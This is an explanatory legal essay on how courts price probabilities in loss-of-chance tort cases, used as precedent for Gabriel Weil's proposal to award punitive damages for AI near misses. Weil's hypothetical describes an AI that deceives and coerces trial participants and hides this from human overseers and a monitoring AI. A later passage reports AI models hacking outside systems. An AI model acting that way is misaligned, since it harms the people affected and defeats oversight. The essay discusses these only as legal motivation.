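# Loss-of-chance, increased-risk and medical-monitoring claims as precedents for pricing the risk of AI catastrophe

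## What does it mean for a court to put a price on a probability?

In loss-of-chance, increased-risk and medical-monitoring claims, plaintiffs (the people suing) ask a court to award money based on a probability. In a loss-of-chance claim, negligence has reduced a patient's chance of a better outcome, but nobody can show that it probably caused the bad one. In an increased-risk claim, the plaintiff wants payment now because the defendant has made a future illness or injury more likely. A medical-monitoring claim is for the cost of tests that would catch a disease early in people whom the defendant wrongfully exposed to a hazard. American courts have disagreed about such claims for decades. The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence because Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has proposed that courts charge AI developers for the risk of catastrophes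 that never happened. He would multiply the probability of the catastrophe by its cost and add the result to the damages in a lawsuit over a smaller harm.

### The parts of a negligence case

Loss-of-chance, increased-risk and medical-monitoring claims belong to tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Tort covers car accidents, trespass, defective products and medical malpractice, and many tort claims allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. To win a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove all four elements listed in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025): duty, breach, causation and damages. Suppose a doctor reads a scan carelessly and misses a tumor, and the patient dies. She owed him competent care (duty) and didn't provide it (breach). A careful reading would have saved him (causation), and his family lost his company and his income (damages).

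Some activities instead fall under strict liability, where the plaintiff does not have to prove a lack of care but must still prove causation. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were.

Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. Courts also require proximate cause, a separate test that excludes consequences too remote or too hard to foresee, but most problems with probabilities arise in factual causation. Under the preponderance standard, the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases, a fact is established if it is more likely than not, meaning its probability is above 50%. The plaintiff carries the burden of proof, so an exact tie goes to the defendant.

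A plaintiff who wins usually receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to leave her as well off as if the injury had never happened. Punitive damages come on top of that, to punish the defendant and deter others. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says that juries find the facts and set the amounts with wide discretion, and that a judge can overturn a result only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. He adds that the judge decides, as a question of law, whether punitive damages are available, and that the current threshold is malice or recklessness.

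### Doubt about the cause and doubt about the amount

Proof of causation is all-or-nothing. Suppose the death of the patient with the missed tumor is valued at $1 million. If the jury finds a 51% probability that the careless reading caused it, the family receives $1 million. At 49%, it receives nothing. The court treats a past fact as certain if its probability is above 50%, and as false otherwise. The traditional justification is that the past event either happened or did not, and that a defendant should not pay partial damages for something he probably did not do.

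Courts treat the size of a proven loss differently. Suppose negligence has disabled a 40-year-old welder, and nobody disputes the cause. His lost earnings depend on how long he would have lived and worked, which no witness can know. Economists estimate this from life-expectancy tables, based on the death rates of large populations, and from similar figures for how long people stay in work. One common method multiplies the pay for each future year by the probability that he would have been alive and employed in that year. If he had a 30% chance of still working at 68, for pay of $60,000, that year adds $18,000 to the award, before any discount for early payment. The award includes that year even though he would more likely than not have earned nothing in it.

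The $18,000 is an expected value: the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. Nobody thinks the welder would have earned exactly that, but a court that has found the defendant responsible must name some figure, and zero would be a worse guess. Judges often add that a proven wrongdoer should bear the uncertainty he created. American courts generally refuse damages they consider speculative, and many award damages for a particular future complication only if it is probable. Still, once causation is proved, a court can use a probability below 50% to calculate damages, whereas the claim fails if the probability of causation itself is that low. Much of the litigation over lost chances is about whether a given probability belongs to causation or to damages.

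### Four different probabilities

It is easy to run together several things that a plaintiff might be asking a court to price.

- The probability that past negligence caused a harm which has occurred. The patient is dead, and the experts think there is a 40% chance that a careful reading of the scan would have saved him. The loss-of-chance doctrine is a response to cases like his.
- The probability that an injured person will get worse. A careless driver has fractured a cyclist's skull, and the cyclist now has a 10% chance of developing epilepsy. The driver already owes her something; the dispute is over whether the 10% adds to it.
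- The probability that an exposed but healthy person will fall ill. A factory has let solvent into a family's well. Everyone in the house feels fine, and all of them have a somewhat higher risk of cancer than they had before.
- The probability that an incident could have become a catastrophe. An incident of this sort, which caused limited harm or none but could have caused far more, is a near miss.

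The dead patient's outcome is known, and only its cause is in doubt. The cyclist and the family will eventually learn whether the disease develops, though if one of the family gets cancer, it may remain unclear whether the solvent caused it. A near miss is odder because nothing further will happen. In the AXRP interview, Weil grants that, in a sense, "ex post the risk of a worse harm is zero". The probability describes the risk at an earlier moment, and no later event will confirm or refute it. The people whom the catastrophe would have killed also suffered no injury for which they could sue.

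### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) starts from a standard economic argument. A company that trains and deploys an advanced AI system creates risks for people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, and it will take too many of those risks because it does not pay for them. Making it pay for the harm it causes would correct the incentive. Weil argues that this works for ordinary harms but fails for the largest, which he thinks make up most of the expected harm.

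The difficulty is that some catastrophes are uninsurable. The harm would be so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it, or no court would remain to order payment. Human extinction is the extreme case, but much smaller disasters would also exceed what a company and its insurers could pay. Weil told AXRP that, as he understands it, liability policies top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so $10 billion covers about a thousand deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion on the same scale, though tort awards tend to be somewhat lower. The company would go bankrupt and most of the judgment would go unpaid. Weil observes that the company has no financial reason to care about any further harm beyond the point of bankruptcy. Compensatory damages therefore give it the same incentive to avoid a disaster that costs ten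 times its assets as one that costs a thousand times its assets.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting punitive damages in near-miss cases, before any catastrophe occurs. The award would equal the probability of an uninsurable catastrophe multiplied by its cost. In Weil's hypothetical case, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue. One hundred of them have each suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million.

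The jury (or a judge sitting without one) also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The rest is multiplication:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

$2 billion ÷ 100 plaintiffs = $20 million each

Each participant receives $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 200 to 1. Across many deployments, a 0.2% chance means one catastrophe, on average, for every 500 systems of this kind. If each of the 500 led to a near-miss lawsuit and a $2 billion award, the awards would total $1 trillion, the cost of the one catastrophe for which nobody could collect.

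An equal split suits the example because the plaintiffs' injuries are equal. For other cases Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, where a plaintiff's share S is

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the total expected harm that is too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages and CT is the total expected harm that a court could compensate, so a plaintiff who suffered a tenth of the compensable harm would get a tenth of the punitive damages. The last fraction reflects how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of this injury would also halve the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut the chance of catastrophe by only 10%. EA is the average of EP over all the compensable harms. The purpose is to stop a developer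 from escaping liability by suppressing small, embarrassing failures without reducing the catastrophic risk.

The jury measures N as the expected harm at the time the company trained or deployed the system, as a reasonable person would have estimated it with the information the company had or should have had. The lawsuit itself shows that something was wrong with the system. Weil would let experts use that knowledge to choose which paths to disaster to investigate, but not to raise their estimate of how likely those paths were. He is less strict in his other accounts. He told AXRP that "we can update on the fact that it failed in this particular way", so long as the jury does not overdo it, because the failure may reveal what the developer should have known.

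A $2 billion award makes the developer expect to pay $2 billion only if the lawsuit was certain to come. If a deployment like this one had just a 10% chance of producing the injuries, a developer deciding beforehand would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it was creating. Read literally, the general formula corrects this shortfall, because CT is *expected* compensable harm. CT then falls to $1 million (10% of $10 million), which raises each plaintiff's share to $200 million and the total to $20 billion. But Weil also writes that finding CT is mostly a matter of estimating the compensable harm the system has actually done, which would put CT back at $10 million and the total back at $2 billion. The $20 billion award is above the ceiling he gives for insurance.

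Because of that ceiling, the scheme depends on how often near misses occur. In *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil calculates that with 1,000 "warning shots" for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with ten they can address only ten times that sum. If a dangerous system gives no warning, there will be no lawsuit in which to collect those damages. Weil accepts that some other form of regulation might be necessary where that is likely.

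### What has become of the proposal

Weil acknowledges that his proposal would require a change in the law. Courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and accept punitive awards at a very high multiple of compensatory damages, which judges have resisted on constitutional grounds. He thinks state courts have the power to make the change, but that legislation would be quicker and clearer. He also calls estimating a figure like the 0.2% a "formidable epistemic challenge", but points out that any policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, even if only implicitly.

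Weil has since repeated the proposal. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), written partly by staff of a Japanese insurance group, recommended expanding punitive damages to cover uninsurable risks. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard, Weil combined such damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities (announced in Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026).

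Legislators have so far taken more interest in strict liability. Weil helped design a 2025 Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that would make developers liable for certain wrongs by their systems when no user or intermediary is at fault. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would enact much the same rule. It covers injuries "factually and proximately caused" by an AI system whose conduct would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult had done the same, and it has no clause on punitive damages. A committee recommended in March 2026 that the bill be held for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

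Debate in Washington over AI liability moved quickly in the autumn of 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. At a hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, even the Trump administration has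 embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. No court or legislature is known to have adopted Weil's formula.

A judge new to the formula would look for precedents. The nearest are cases brought by patients who lost a chance of recovery and by families whose wells were contaminated. In those cases, courts have had to decide whether a probability is worth money, how much, and on what evidence. What do their answers imply for an award calculated by multiplying a small, disputed probability by an enormous loss?

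## Why do some courts pay for a lost chance of survival, and why do others refuse?

In 1974 Leslie Herskovits, a longtime patient of the Group Health Cooperative in Washington State, went to its doctors with chest pain and a persistent cough. They took an occasional X-ray and gave him cough medicine. The next year he saw an outside doctor, Jonathan Ostrow, who suspected lung cancer, and tests soon confirmed it. Surgeons removed the lung in July 1975. Herskovits died 20 months later, at 60.

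Ostrow testified that if the tumor was still at stage 1 in December 1974, a diagnosis then would have given Herskovits a 39% chance of living five more years. When doctors found the cancer six months later, his chance was 25%. For the appeal, both sides assumed that negligence had reduced his chance by those 14 percentage points.

Herskovits's widow sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case before it reached a jury. The dismissal was correct under the preponderance standard. Even with a prompt diagnosis, Herskovits would have had a 61% chance of dying within five years, so nobody could show that the delay had probably killed him.

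The problem is easier to see with 100 patients like him. With prompt diagnosis, 61 die. That is the background risk, B, the probability of the harm without the negligence. With late diagnosis, 75 die, which is the total risk, C. The delay accounts for 14 of the 75 deaths, so the probability that it caused any one of them is

(C − B) ÷ C = 14 ÷ 75, or about 19%

This figure exceeds 50% only if C is more than twice B. If B is above 50%, C would have to be above 100%, which is impossible. Under the ordinary rule, a doctor therefore can't be liable for the death of a patient who would probably have died anyway, however careless the treatment.

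Pressman (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Tort Law* that the families of some patients with better odds also recover nothing. When negligence adds 25 percentage points to a patient's risk of death, the family's recovery depends on the starting risk. If the risk rises from 30% to 55%, negligence accounts for 25 of every 55 deaths, less than half, and the family gets nothing. If it rises from 10% to 35%, negligence accounts for 25 of every 35, more than half, and the family can recover in full.

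### Two routes to the same result

The Washington Supreme Court revived the widow's claim by six votes to three, but the six disagreed about why. Justice Dore (1983), in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound*, wrote for himself and one colleague that dismissing such cases would be "a blanket release from liability for doctors and hospitals" whenever the patient's odds were below even. He reasoned that the defendant in most injury cases has set a harmful force in motion, whereas a careless doctor has failed to protect the patient from a force already at work. The jury in a case against a doctor therefore has to consider what might have happened as well as what did. Dore proposed to relax the proof of causation by asking the plaintiff to prove only that the negligence had increased the risk. The jury could then decide whether that increase was a "substantial factor" in the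 death.

Dore took this approach from a Pennsylvania case, *Hamil v. Bashline* (1978). Justice Pearson, writing for four of the nine judges, objected that the patient in *Hamil* had had a 75% chance of survival, so his family could have won under the ordinary rule. Pearson thought the court should first decide what the injury was. The widow's case failed if the injury was her husband's death, but if it was the reduction in his chance of surviving, she had the evidence she needed, because Ostrow had testified that the delay probably caused that reduction.

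The idea came from a 1981 article in the *Yale Law Journal* by the law professor Joseph King. King argued that courts were confusing the cause of a loss with its size. If a doctor overlooks a cancer that had a 30% chance of cure, the patient cannot prove that the doctor denied him a cure, but he can prove, on the ordinary standard, that the doctor denied him a 30% chance of one. The court can then account for the 30% when it sets the damages.

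King argued that the all-or-nothing rule is arbitrary and spares negligent doctors from paying for losses they have demonstrably caused across many patients. King also objected that the rule lets doctors benefit from uncertainty their own negligence created, and that judges are tempted to bend other rules when the result seems cruel. Pearson found an example in New York, where a court had upheld a full $55,000 verdict for a death even though the plaintiff's expert put the patient's chance of survival with proper treatment at "maybe 40%".

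Justice Brachtenbach, dissenting, imagined a town with three blue cabs and one yellow one, where a cab hits a pedestrian who doesn't see its color. There is a 75% chance that the cab was blue, but if that were enough to win, the blue cab company would have to pay for every accident involving an unidentified cab. He wanted evidence that Herskovits himself was one of the patients whom early diagnosis would have helped. If anything, the record suggested that he wasn't, because the tumor's position made surgery harder. Justice Dolliver dissented on the simpler ground that Herskovits would probably have died whether his chance of survival was 39% or 25%.

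Washington later extended its rule from deaths to disabilities, in a case about a head injury covered by Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS.

### The Massachusetts version

The fullest defense of paying for lost chances came 25 years after *Herskovits*, in a case about the death of Kimiyoshi Matsuyama. He was 42 when he first saw Dr. Neil Birnbaum in 1995, and his records showed stomach trouble going back to 1988. He smoked and had spent his first 24 years in Japan and Korea, and Birnbaum knew that this history put him at a much higher risk of stomach cancer than most Americans. Birnbaum diagnosed reflux and recommended over-the-counter drugs. Matsuyama came back in 1996 with worse pain. In 1998 he tested positive for a bacterium associated with stomach cancer, and Birnbaum treated the infection but did not order the examination that would have settled the diagnosis. In May 1999, when Matsuyama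 was vomiting and losing weight, a scan showed a tumor. He died that October.

The jury found that Matsuyama had a 37.5% chance of survival when Birnbaum was first negligent. It valued the death at $875,000 and awarded his wife and son 37.5% of that, or $328,125, for the lost chance. The estate received another $160,000 for his pain and suffering.

In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), Chief Justice Marshall upheld the verdict, rejecting Dore's approach and adopting Pearson's. The plaintiff must still prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence, but needs to show only that the negligence reduced the patient's chance of a better outcome. Marshall treated that chance as part of the patient's condition, and therefore as something a doctor can injure.

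Birnbaum's lawyers had called a probability of survival speculative. Marshall replied that the size of a probability is separate from how confidently anyone can estimate it. Given equally good evidence, a finding of 49% is no more speculative than one of 51%. By this reasoning, a very small probability is not speculative just because it is small. The plaintiff still needs reliable evidence for the number, and Marshall thought cancer survival statistics were reliable enough.

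The defendants also warned that the rule would spread to every kind of tort. In response, Marshall limited the decision to medical malpractice and gave four reasons.

- Reliable expert evidence about chances is more often available in medicine than in some other fields.
- A patient goes to a doctor expecting every reasonable effort to secure the best outcome, so reducing the chance of that outcome defeats the purpose of the relationship.
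- Patients often have less than even odds when they first seek treatment, so the all-or-nothing rule does more damage here than elsewhere.
- Without the rule, the cost of negligence falls on the patient, who is less able than the doctor to prevent it.

The argument about who can best prevent the harm would apply to many defendants, including AI developers. The first two reasons are harder to apply to them, because a company whose system endangers strangers has not undertaken to improve their chances, and there are no survival tables for AI catastrophes.

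### Objections to each theory

Some courts refuse because a looser standard of causation is hard to confine to medicine. If a cancer patient can recover without proving that negligence probably caused the harm, a court needs a reason to hold a factory's neighbors or the buyer of a defective product to a stricter standard. The Nebraska Supreme Court found no such reason and rejected the loss-of-chance doctrine in 2017. In *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993), the Texas Supreme Court similarly worried that if it recognized lost chances in medicine, a client who lost a lawsuit he would probably have lost anyway could sue his lawyer for reducing his chance of winning.

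Some versions of the relaxed standard of causation keep the all-or-nothing award, so a family with weak proof recovers full damages for the death. Judge Chasanow (1990), in *Fennell v. Southern Maryland Hospital Center, Inc.*, wrote that this "merely improves the plaintiff's odds of receiving all rather than nothing."

*Fennell* is also the best statement of the argument against treating the lost chance as the injury. Cora Fennell went to a Maryland emergency room with a severe headache at 2:30 one morning in 1981. A scan about an hour later showed swelling in her brain. The family's expert said doctors should have performed a lumbar puncture within half an hour and treated the swelling at once. No treating physician saw her between 4:00 and about 7:30, shortly before her heart stopped. She had meningitis, and the expert put her chance of survival with proper care at 40%.

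Her family asked for damages for the lost chance alone, following King. Chasanow suspected that this was "an exercise in semantics." If negligence cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 10% and he recovers anyway, he has lost the same 30 percentage points as a patient who died. If the chance is the injury, he should be compensated too. Chasanow observed that courts that recognize lost chances award damages only when the patient dies, which suggests that they are really compensating for the possibility that negligence caused the death.

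According to Pressman, the law professor Kenneth Simons has pointed out that the same logic, taken to an extreme, would let everyone whom a speeding driver endangered collect damages, even if the driver hit nobody. Most of those people would never learn that they had been at risk. A system that paid for exposure alone would also give the same small sum to the person who was hurt and the person who wasn't. A court can avoid these results by requiring that the harm occur, but then it has to explain why someone whose injury is a lost chance must also suffer the outcome before recovering damages. This difficulty is greatest for any attempt to charge for a near miss, because the harm never occurred.

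Chasanow also compared how often each rule produces the wrong result. Suppose 99 cancer patients each have a one-in-three chance of survival, and all of them receive negligent care and die. Proper care would have saved 33. Under the traditional rule, no family receives anything, so the result is wrong in 33 cases. Under the loss-of-chance rule, every family receives a third of the value of a life, so all 99 awards are wrong, too low for 33 families and too high for the other 66.

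This count gives small and large mistakes the same weight, but the loss-of-chance rule still does worse when the mistakes are measured in dollars. If each life is worth $1 million, the traditional rule underpays families by $33 million. The loss-of-chance rule underpays 33 families by a total of $22 million and overpays 66 families by the same amount, so its errors come to $44 million. However, it makes the doctors pay the right total, $33 million, which is the value of the 33 lives lost through their negligence. Under the traditional rule they owe nothing. A judge may reasonably prefer the traditional rule if the aim is to do right by each family, but should prefer the loss-of-chance rule if the aim is to make doctors bear the cost of their carelessness. Weil's formula depends entirely on the second aim, since the individual award in his example doesn't correspond to any loss the plaintiff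 suffered.

*Fennell* also notes that doctors already overpay when the patient would probably have survived. If a patient with a 51% chance of survival dies after negligent care, the family gets full damages, with no deduction for the 49% chance that he would have died anyway. If courts keep these full awards and add partial awards for patients whose chance was below 50%, doctors as a group will pay for more deaths than they caused.

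In dissent, Judge Adkins replied that tort law "is not about mathematical niceties." He thought it was about fairness to blameless people harmed by someone else's wrongdoing, and he saw no reason to drop that principle when the harm was the loss of a chance below 51%.

### Attempts at a better theory

Three law professors have recently tried to give the doctrine a stronger justification. One of them, Simons, argues that redefining the injury is an unnecessary fiction, and that courts should say openly that they are making an exception to the usual standard of proof. Courts have made other exceptions. If two careless people each start a fire, and either fire alone would have burned down a house, neither can escape liability by blaming the other. Some courts have also made manufacturers of the drug DES pay partial compensation to plaintiffs who could not show whose product had injured them.

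Mark Geistfeld argues that a doctor's duty to give very sick patients competent care means little if the sickness is always a complete defense. He would therefore stop doctors from using a patient's existing illness to avoid liability, and would have the jury consider the illness when it sets damages.

Pressman finds both accounts inadequate and concludes that it is a mistake to look for a limit. He sees the typical case as a chance that the doctor caused a loss, rather than a certainty that the doctor caused the loss of a chance. The same uncertainty arises with defective products and toxic chemicals, so he would allow partial damages there as well. He would also reduce the awards of plaintiffs who now win in full, which answers the complaint about balance in *Fennell*. One award he would make partial comes from a 1972 case, in which negligence had raised a heart patient's risk of death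 from 15% to between 30% and 35% and the plaintiff was entitled to full damages.

Pressman's proposal would end the doctrine's arbitrary restriction to medical cases, but it would reduce compensation for many people who can already prove their cases, and he does not know whether total payments would rise or fall. It would still require that the harm has happened, so even this most expansive version of the doctrine would not compensate someone who was merely put at risk.

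### Leaving it to the legislature

Courts that refuse to award damages for lost chances often add that the choice isn't theirs to make. In *Fennell*, the Maryland court worried that juries would have to work through "bewildering sets of numbers" from rival experts. It also expected more malpractice suits and higher insurance premiums, and thought the legislature was better placed to weigh those costs. Some increase is likely, because the loss-of-chance rule gives value to claims that used to be worth nothing. Comparing states with and without the rule could help show how large the increase would be.

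Maryland's court returned to the subject in the case of Stephanie Wadsworth, who had been treated for breast cancer years before a 2013 scan showed a possible cancer on her collarbone. Her oncologist did not tell her. She learned of the cancer three years later, after a fall, and died in 2017. Nobody thought she could have been cured, but one expert testified that the average patient like her would have lived 80 months from the date of the scan, about two and a half years longer than she did. Her husband sued for that lost time.

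Chief Judge Getty (2022), in *Scott Wadsworth, et al. v. Poornima Sharma, et al*, treated the family's claim as one for loss of chance, because the patient's chance of surviving the disease had been below 50%, and dismissed it. He noted that the legislature had left the court's earlier rulings alone for 35 years, and took this as agreement. Two judges dissented. The result is harsher than the traditional rule that King criticized, since King assumed that even that rule let a family recover to the extent that negligence had hastened the death. Maryland has not changed its position since, according to Aziz (2026).

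North Carolina refused to compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery in 2020. Anita Parkes had a stroke, and her doctor failed to give her a clot-dissolving drug that must be given within three hours. In the study her expert relied on, between 20% and 26% of untreated patients recovered well, and the drug raised that share by 13 percentage points. In *Parkes v. Hermann*, Justice Newby held that paying her would mean awarding damages for a mere possibility, and that any such change in the law should come from the legislature. He relied on a 1937 decision in which the same court said that "the rights of the parties cannot be determined upon chance."

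Justice Earls pointed out in dissent that the patient in the 1937 case had lost no chance, because other doctors had treated his broken neck in time and it could not be repaired. She added that chance already decides every malpractice case to some degree. If a treatment works for 80% of patients and a doctor negligently withholds it, the doctor pays in full even for those it would not have saved. Fangrow also criticizes the majority, noting that its analysis runs only six paragraphs and calling part of its reasoning circular. Parkes's claim was smaller than it looked. The lower court had spoken of a 40% chance, but the study suggests that not getting the drug lowered her chance by about 13 percentage points. A court that accepted her theory would have had to decide which figure to use.

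### Where the states stand

Pressman reports that Hawaii's supreme court surveyed both theories in *Estate of Frey v. Mastroianni* (2020) and decided it needed neither. Hawaii had never required plaintiffs to prove that negligence more likely than not caused their harm. Its test was whether the negligence was a substantial factor, and a jury could consider a lost chance in deciding that. The court called it "incongruous" to treat the chance itself as the injury. This approach is close to Dore's position in *Herskovits* and shares its weakness of giving the jury little guidance on how much to award.

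A survey published in 2015 found that 24 states had adopted some version of the loss-of-chance doctrine, 17 had rejected it, four had put off a decision and five had not yet faced the question. Oregon is not on the list of 24 that Pressman takes from the survey, but it adopted the doctrine in 2017, as Earls noted in *Parkes*, which brings the total in favor to 25. North Carolina has joined the opponents, who now number 17 if the survey had counted Oregon among them and 18 if it had not. Hawaii fits in neither group.

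These totals don't show how the law has changed. Both dissents in *Herskovits* took the same position as a 1971 Ohio decision, which Dolliver quoted at length, but the Ohio Supreme Court overruled that decision in 1996. The earliest states to pay for lost chances mostly relaxed the proof of causation, often without considering an alternative, but since about the mid-1990s most new adopters have treated the lost chance itself as the injury.

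The American Law Institute (2024) has now endorsed that approach. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose Restatements summarize the law. Courts consult them but need not follow them. A 2010 volume took no position on lost chances and warned that without limits the reform was "of potentially enormous scope." Section 8 of the new Restatement on medical malpractice, which the members approved in 2024, recognizes the lost chance as a harm that courts can compensate. The plaintiff must still prove that negligence more likely than not caused the loss of the chance.

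The section takes no position on whether a patient may sue before anyone knows how the illness will end. Its drafters called the question "vexing" and noted that courts had not resolved it. If the lost chance is the injury, the patient has suffered it as soon as the diagnosis comes too late, so it is logical to let the case go ahead. But the drafters also saw that proof is harder before the outcome is known, and that if patients may sue early, the deadline for suing may start to run early too.

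## How is a lost chance turned into a sum of money?

Chief Justice Marshall's opinion in *Matsuyama* gave Massachusetts juries a calculation in five steps. They decide what the full damages for the death would be, then find the patient's chance of survival just before the negligence and his chance after it. They subtract the later chance from the earlier one and multiply the full damages by the difference. The award to Kimiyoshi Matsuyama's family assumed that the negligence had left him no chance at all:

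(37.5% − 0%) × $875,000 = $328,125

The evidence was less definite, since it put his remaining chance between zero and 5%. At 5%, he would have lost 32.5 percentage points and the award would have been $284,375.

The percentage applies only to losses that the patient would probably have suffered anyway. Marshall wrote that if a doctor's mistake causes pain apart from the pain of dying, the doctor must pay for all of that pain. Even courts that reject the loss-of-chance doctrine award full damages for harm the doctor probably caused. *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* (Simons 2023) cites the case of a woman who needed a mastectomy instead of a smaller operation because her doctor diagnosed her breast cancer late.

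### Subtraction and ratio

Marshall's calculation, known as the subtraction method, is easier to compare with the alternative if it starts from the risk of death instead of the chance of survival. If B is the background risk and C is the total risk, the award is full damages multiplied by (C − B). Almost every court that awards partial damages for lost chances uses this method. The alternative, the ratio method, multiplies full damages by (C − B)/C, which is the probability that negligence caused a death that has already happened.

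Simons imagines a doctor who carelessly misses a cancer, raising the patient's risk of death from 30% to 45%. The patient dies, and full damages would be $1 million.

Subtraction: (45% − 30%) × $1 million = $150,000

Ratio: (45% − 30%) ÷ 45% × $1 million = $333,333

The 15% in the first line is the probability, on the day of the mistake, that the patient would die because of it. He also had a 55% chance then of surviving the cancer. By the time of the trial he is dead, and the court is uncertain only about whether he would have died without the mistake. Of every 100 such patients, 45 die, 15 of them because of the negligence.

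Simons credits the most thorough version of this criticism to Robert Rhee, another law professor, who argued in 2013 that the *Matsuyama* formula was a mathematical error. Marshall had illustrated the formula with a patient whose risk of death rose from 55% to 85% and whose full damages were $600,000, which gave an award of $180,000. Out of 100 such patients, 55 would die whatever the doctor did, 30 would die because of the negligence, and 15 would live. Rhee objected to the reference class, the group of similar cases used to estimate a probability. Marshall had in effect divided the 30 deaths caused by negligence by all 100 patients, when only the 85 who died could have a claim. Dividing by 85 instead gives about 35%, and an award of roughly $212,000.

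The two methods agree when negligence removes the patient's whole chance, because the total risk is then 100% and dividing by 100% changes nothing. In an example from King's 1981 article, a heart-attack patient had a 40% chance of survival with proper care and none without it. Negligence raised his risk of death from 60% to 100%, so either method awards 40% of full damages. Apart from one confusing footnote, King did not discuss patients whose chance was reduced but not destroyed.

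Simons thinks the mistake spread through *Herskovits*, where Justice Pearson relied on King's article although the patient still had a 25% chance after the delay. Later courts copied Pearson. His method gives the widow 14% of full damages, and the ratio method would give her 19%. That gap is small, as is the one in *Matsuyama*, which is about $15,000 even if the patient had a 5% chance left. In the 30%-to-45% example, the ratio award is more than twice as large as the award under Pearson's method.

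### What one hundred patients would collect

Simons's main argument for the ratio method is about how much negligent doctors pay in total. Suppose a doctor makes the same mistake with 100 patients who all face the same risks. Thirty die of cancers that would have killed them anyway, 15 die because of the negligence, and 55 recover. At $1 million a life, the doctor has done $15 million of harm. Nobody can tell the 15 from the 30, so all 45 bereaved families sue.

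- With subtraction, each family receives $150,000, and the doctor pays $6.75 million.
- With the ratio method, each family receives $333,333, and the doctor pays $15 million.

If the 45 families all received full damages instead, the doctor would pay $45 million.

Under subtraction, if only the families who sue are paid, the doctor pays the fraction C of the harm, because the number of those families is proportional to C. That fraction is 45% in this example and would be 75% in a group of patients like Herskovits. The less likely the patients were to die, the more of the harm goes unpaid.

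Subtraction would produce the right total if all 100 patients received $150,000, including the 55 who recovered. Simons objects that this would give money to people the doctor is known not to have harmed, at the expense of families who may have lost someone through his negligence. Some legal drafters have answered that survivors rarely sue, but that many bereaved families don't sue either. This is a weak defense of the smaller award, because if few of the families sue, doctors already pay too little and subtraction makes the underpayment worse.

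Simons does accept subtraction when the patient is still alive at trial and nobody knows how the illness will end. She still has a 55% chance of recovery, and 15% is the correct probability that the doctor's mistake will kill her. Whether a court should award her anything at that stage is a separate dispute. He would also use subtraction for a patient who dies in a car crash before the cancer has run its course, since nobody will ever learn whether it would have killed him. But if the patient is alive and the cancer has become incurable, she has no chance of recovery left and the ratio method applies.

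Weil's formula for catastrophe-scaled awards resembles the subtraction method, because it uses the probability of catastrophe when the company deployed the system. He can't use the ratio method, because it starts from a harm that has occurred, and after a near miss the probability that the company caused a catastrophe is zero. His formula also has the same weakness as subtraction, since a company whose dangerous system happens to hurt nobody pays nothing, as does a doctor whose patient recovers.

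### Why courts subtract

The legal argument for subtraction comes from the theory that the lost chance is itself the injury. If a doctor has reduced a patient's chance of survival, it seems natural to measure that chance at the time of the injury, when nobody knew whether the patient would live. On this view, the patient's later death does not change what he lost.

Most of these courts award damages only after a bad outcome, so Simons thinks it is inconsistent for them to measure the loss as if the outcome were unknown. He adds that even if the injury is the loss of a chance, the patients who recovered didn't lose theirs, so they don't belong in the calculation.

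Courts have also defended subtraction by saying that it makes doctors pay only for the harm they cause, and Marshall gave a similar reason in *Matsuyama*. This is a good argument for awarding partial damages rather than nothing, but the example of the 100 patients shows that the ratio method comes closer to that goal. Simons looked for a judicial opinion that compared the two methods and found none, and he concludes that most judges have not noticed that they had a choice. New Jersey may be an exception, since some of its cases seem to favor the ratio. In a Minnesota case, a dissenting judge correctly calculated the ratio for a patient whose chance of survival had fallen from 60% to 40%. He used the result, one-third, to argue that the doctor probably had not caused the harm and should pay nothing.

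Subtraction does have the practical advantage of requiring only the difference between the two chances. An expert might be confident that a delay lowered the patient's chance by 20 percentage points, but unsure whether it fell from 45% to 25% or from 35% to 15%. Simons doubts that this happens often, because studies that reveal the difference will usually report both levels. In this example, the uncertainty would hardly affect the ratio method's result, which is 27% of full damages in the first case and 24% in the second.

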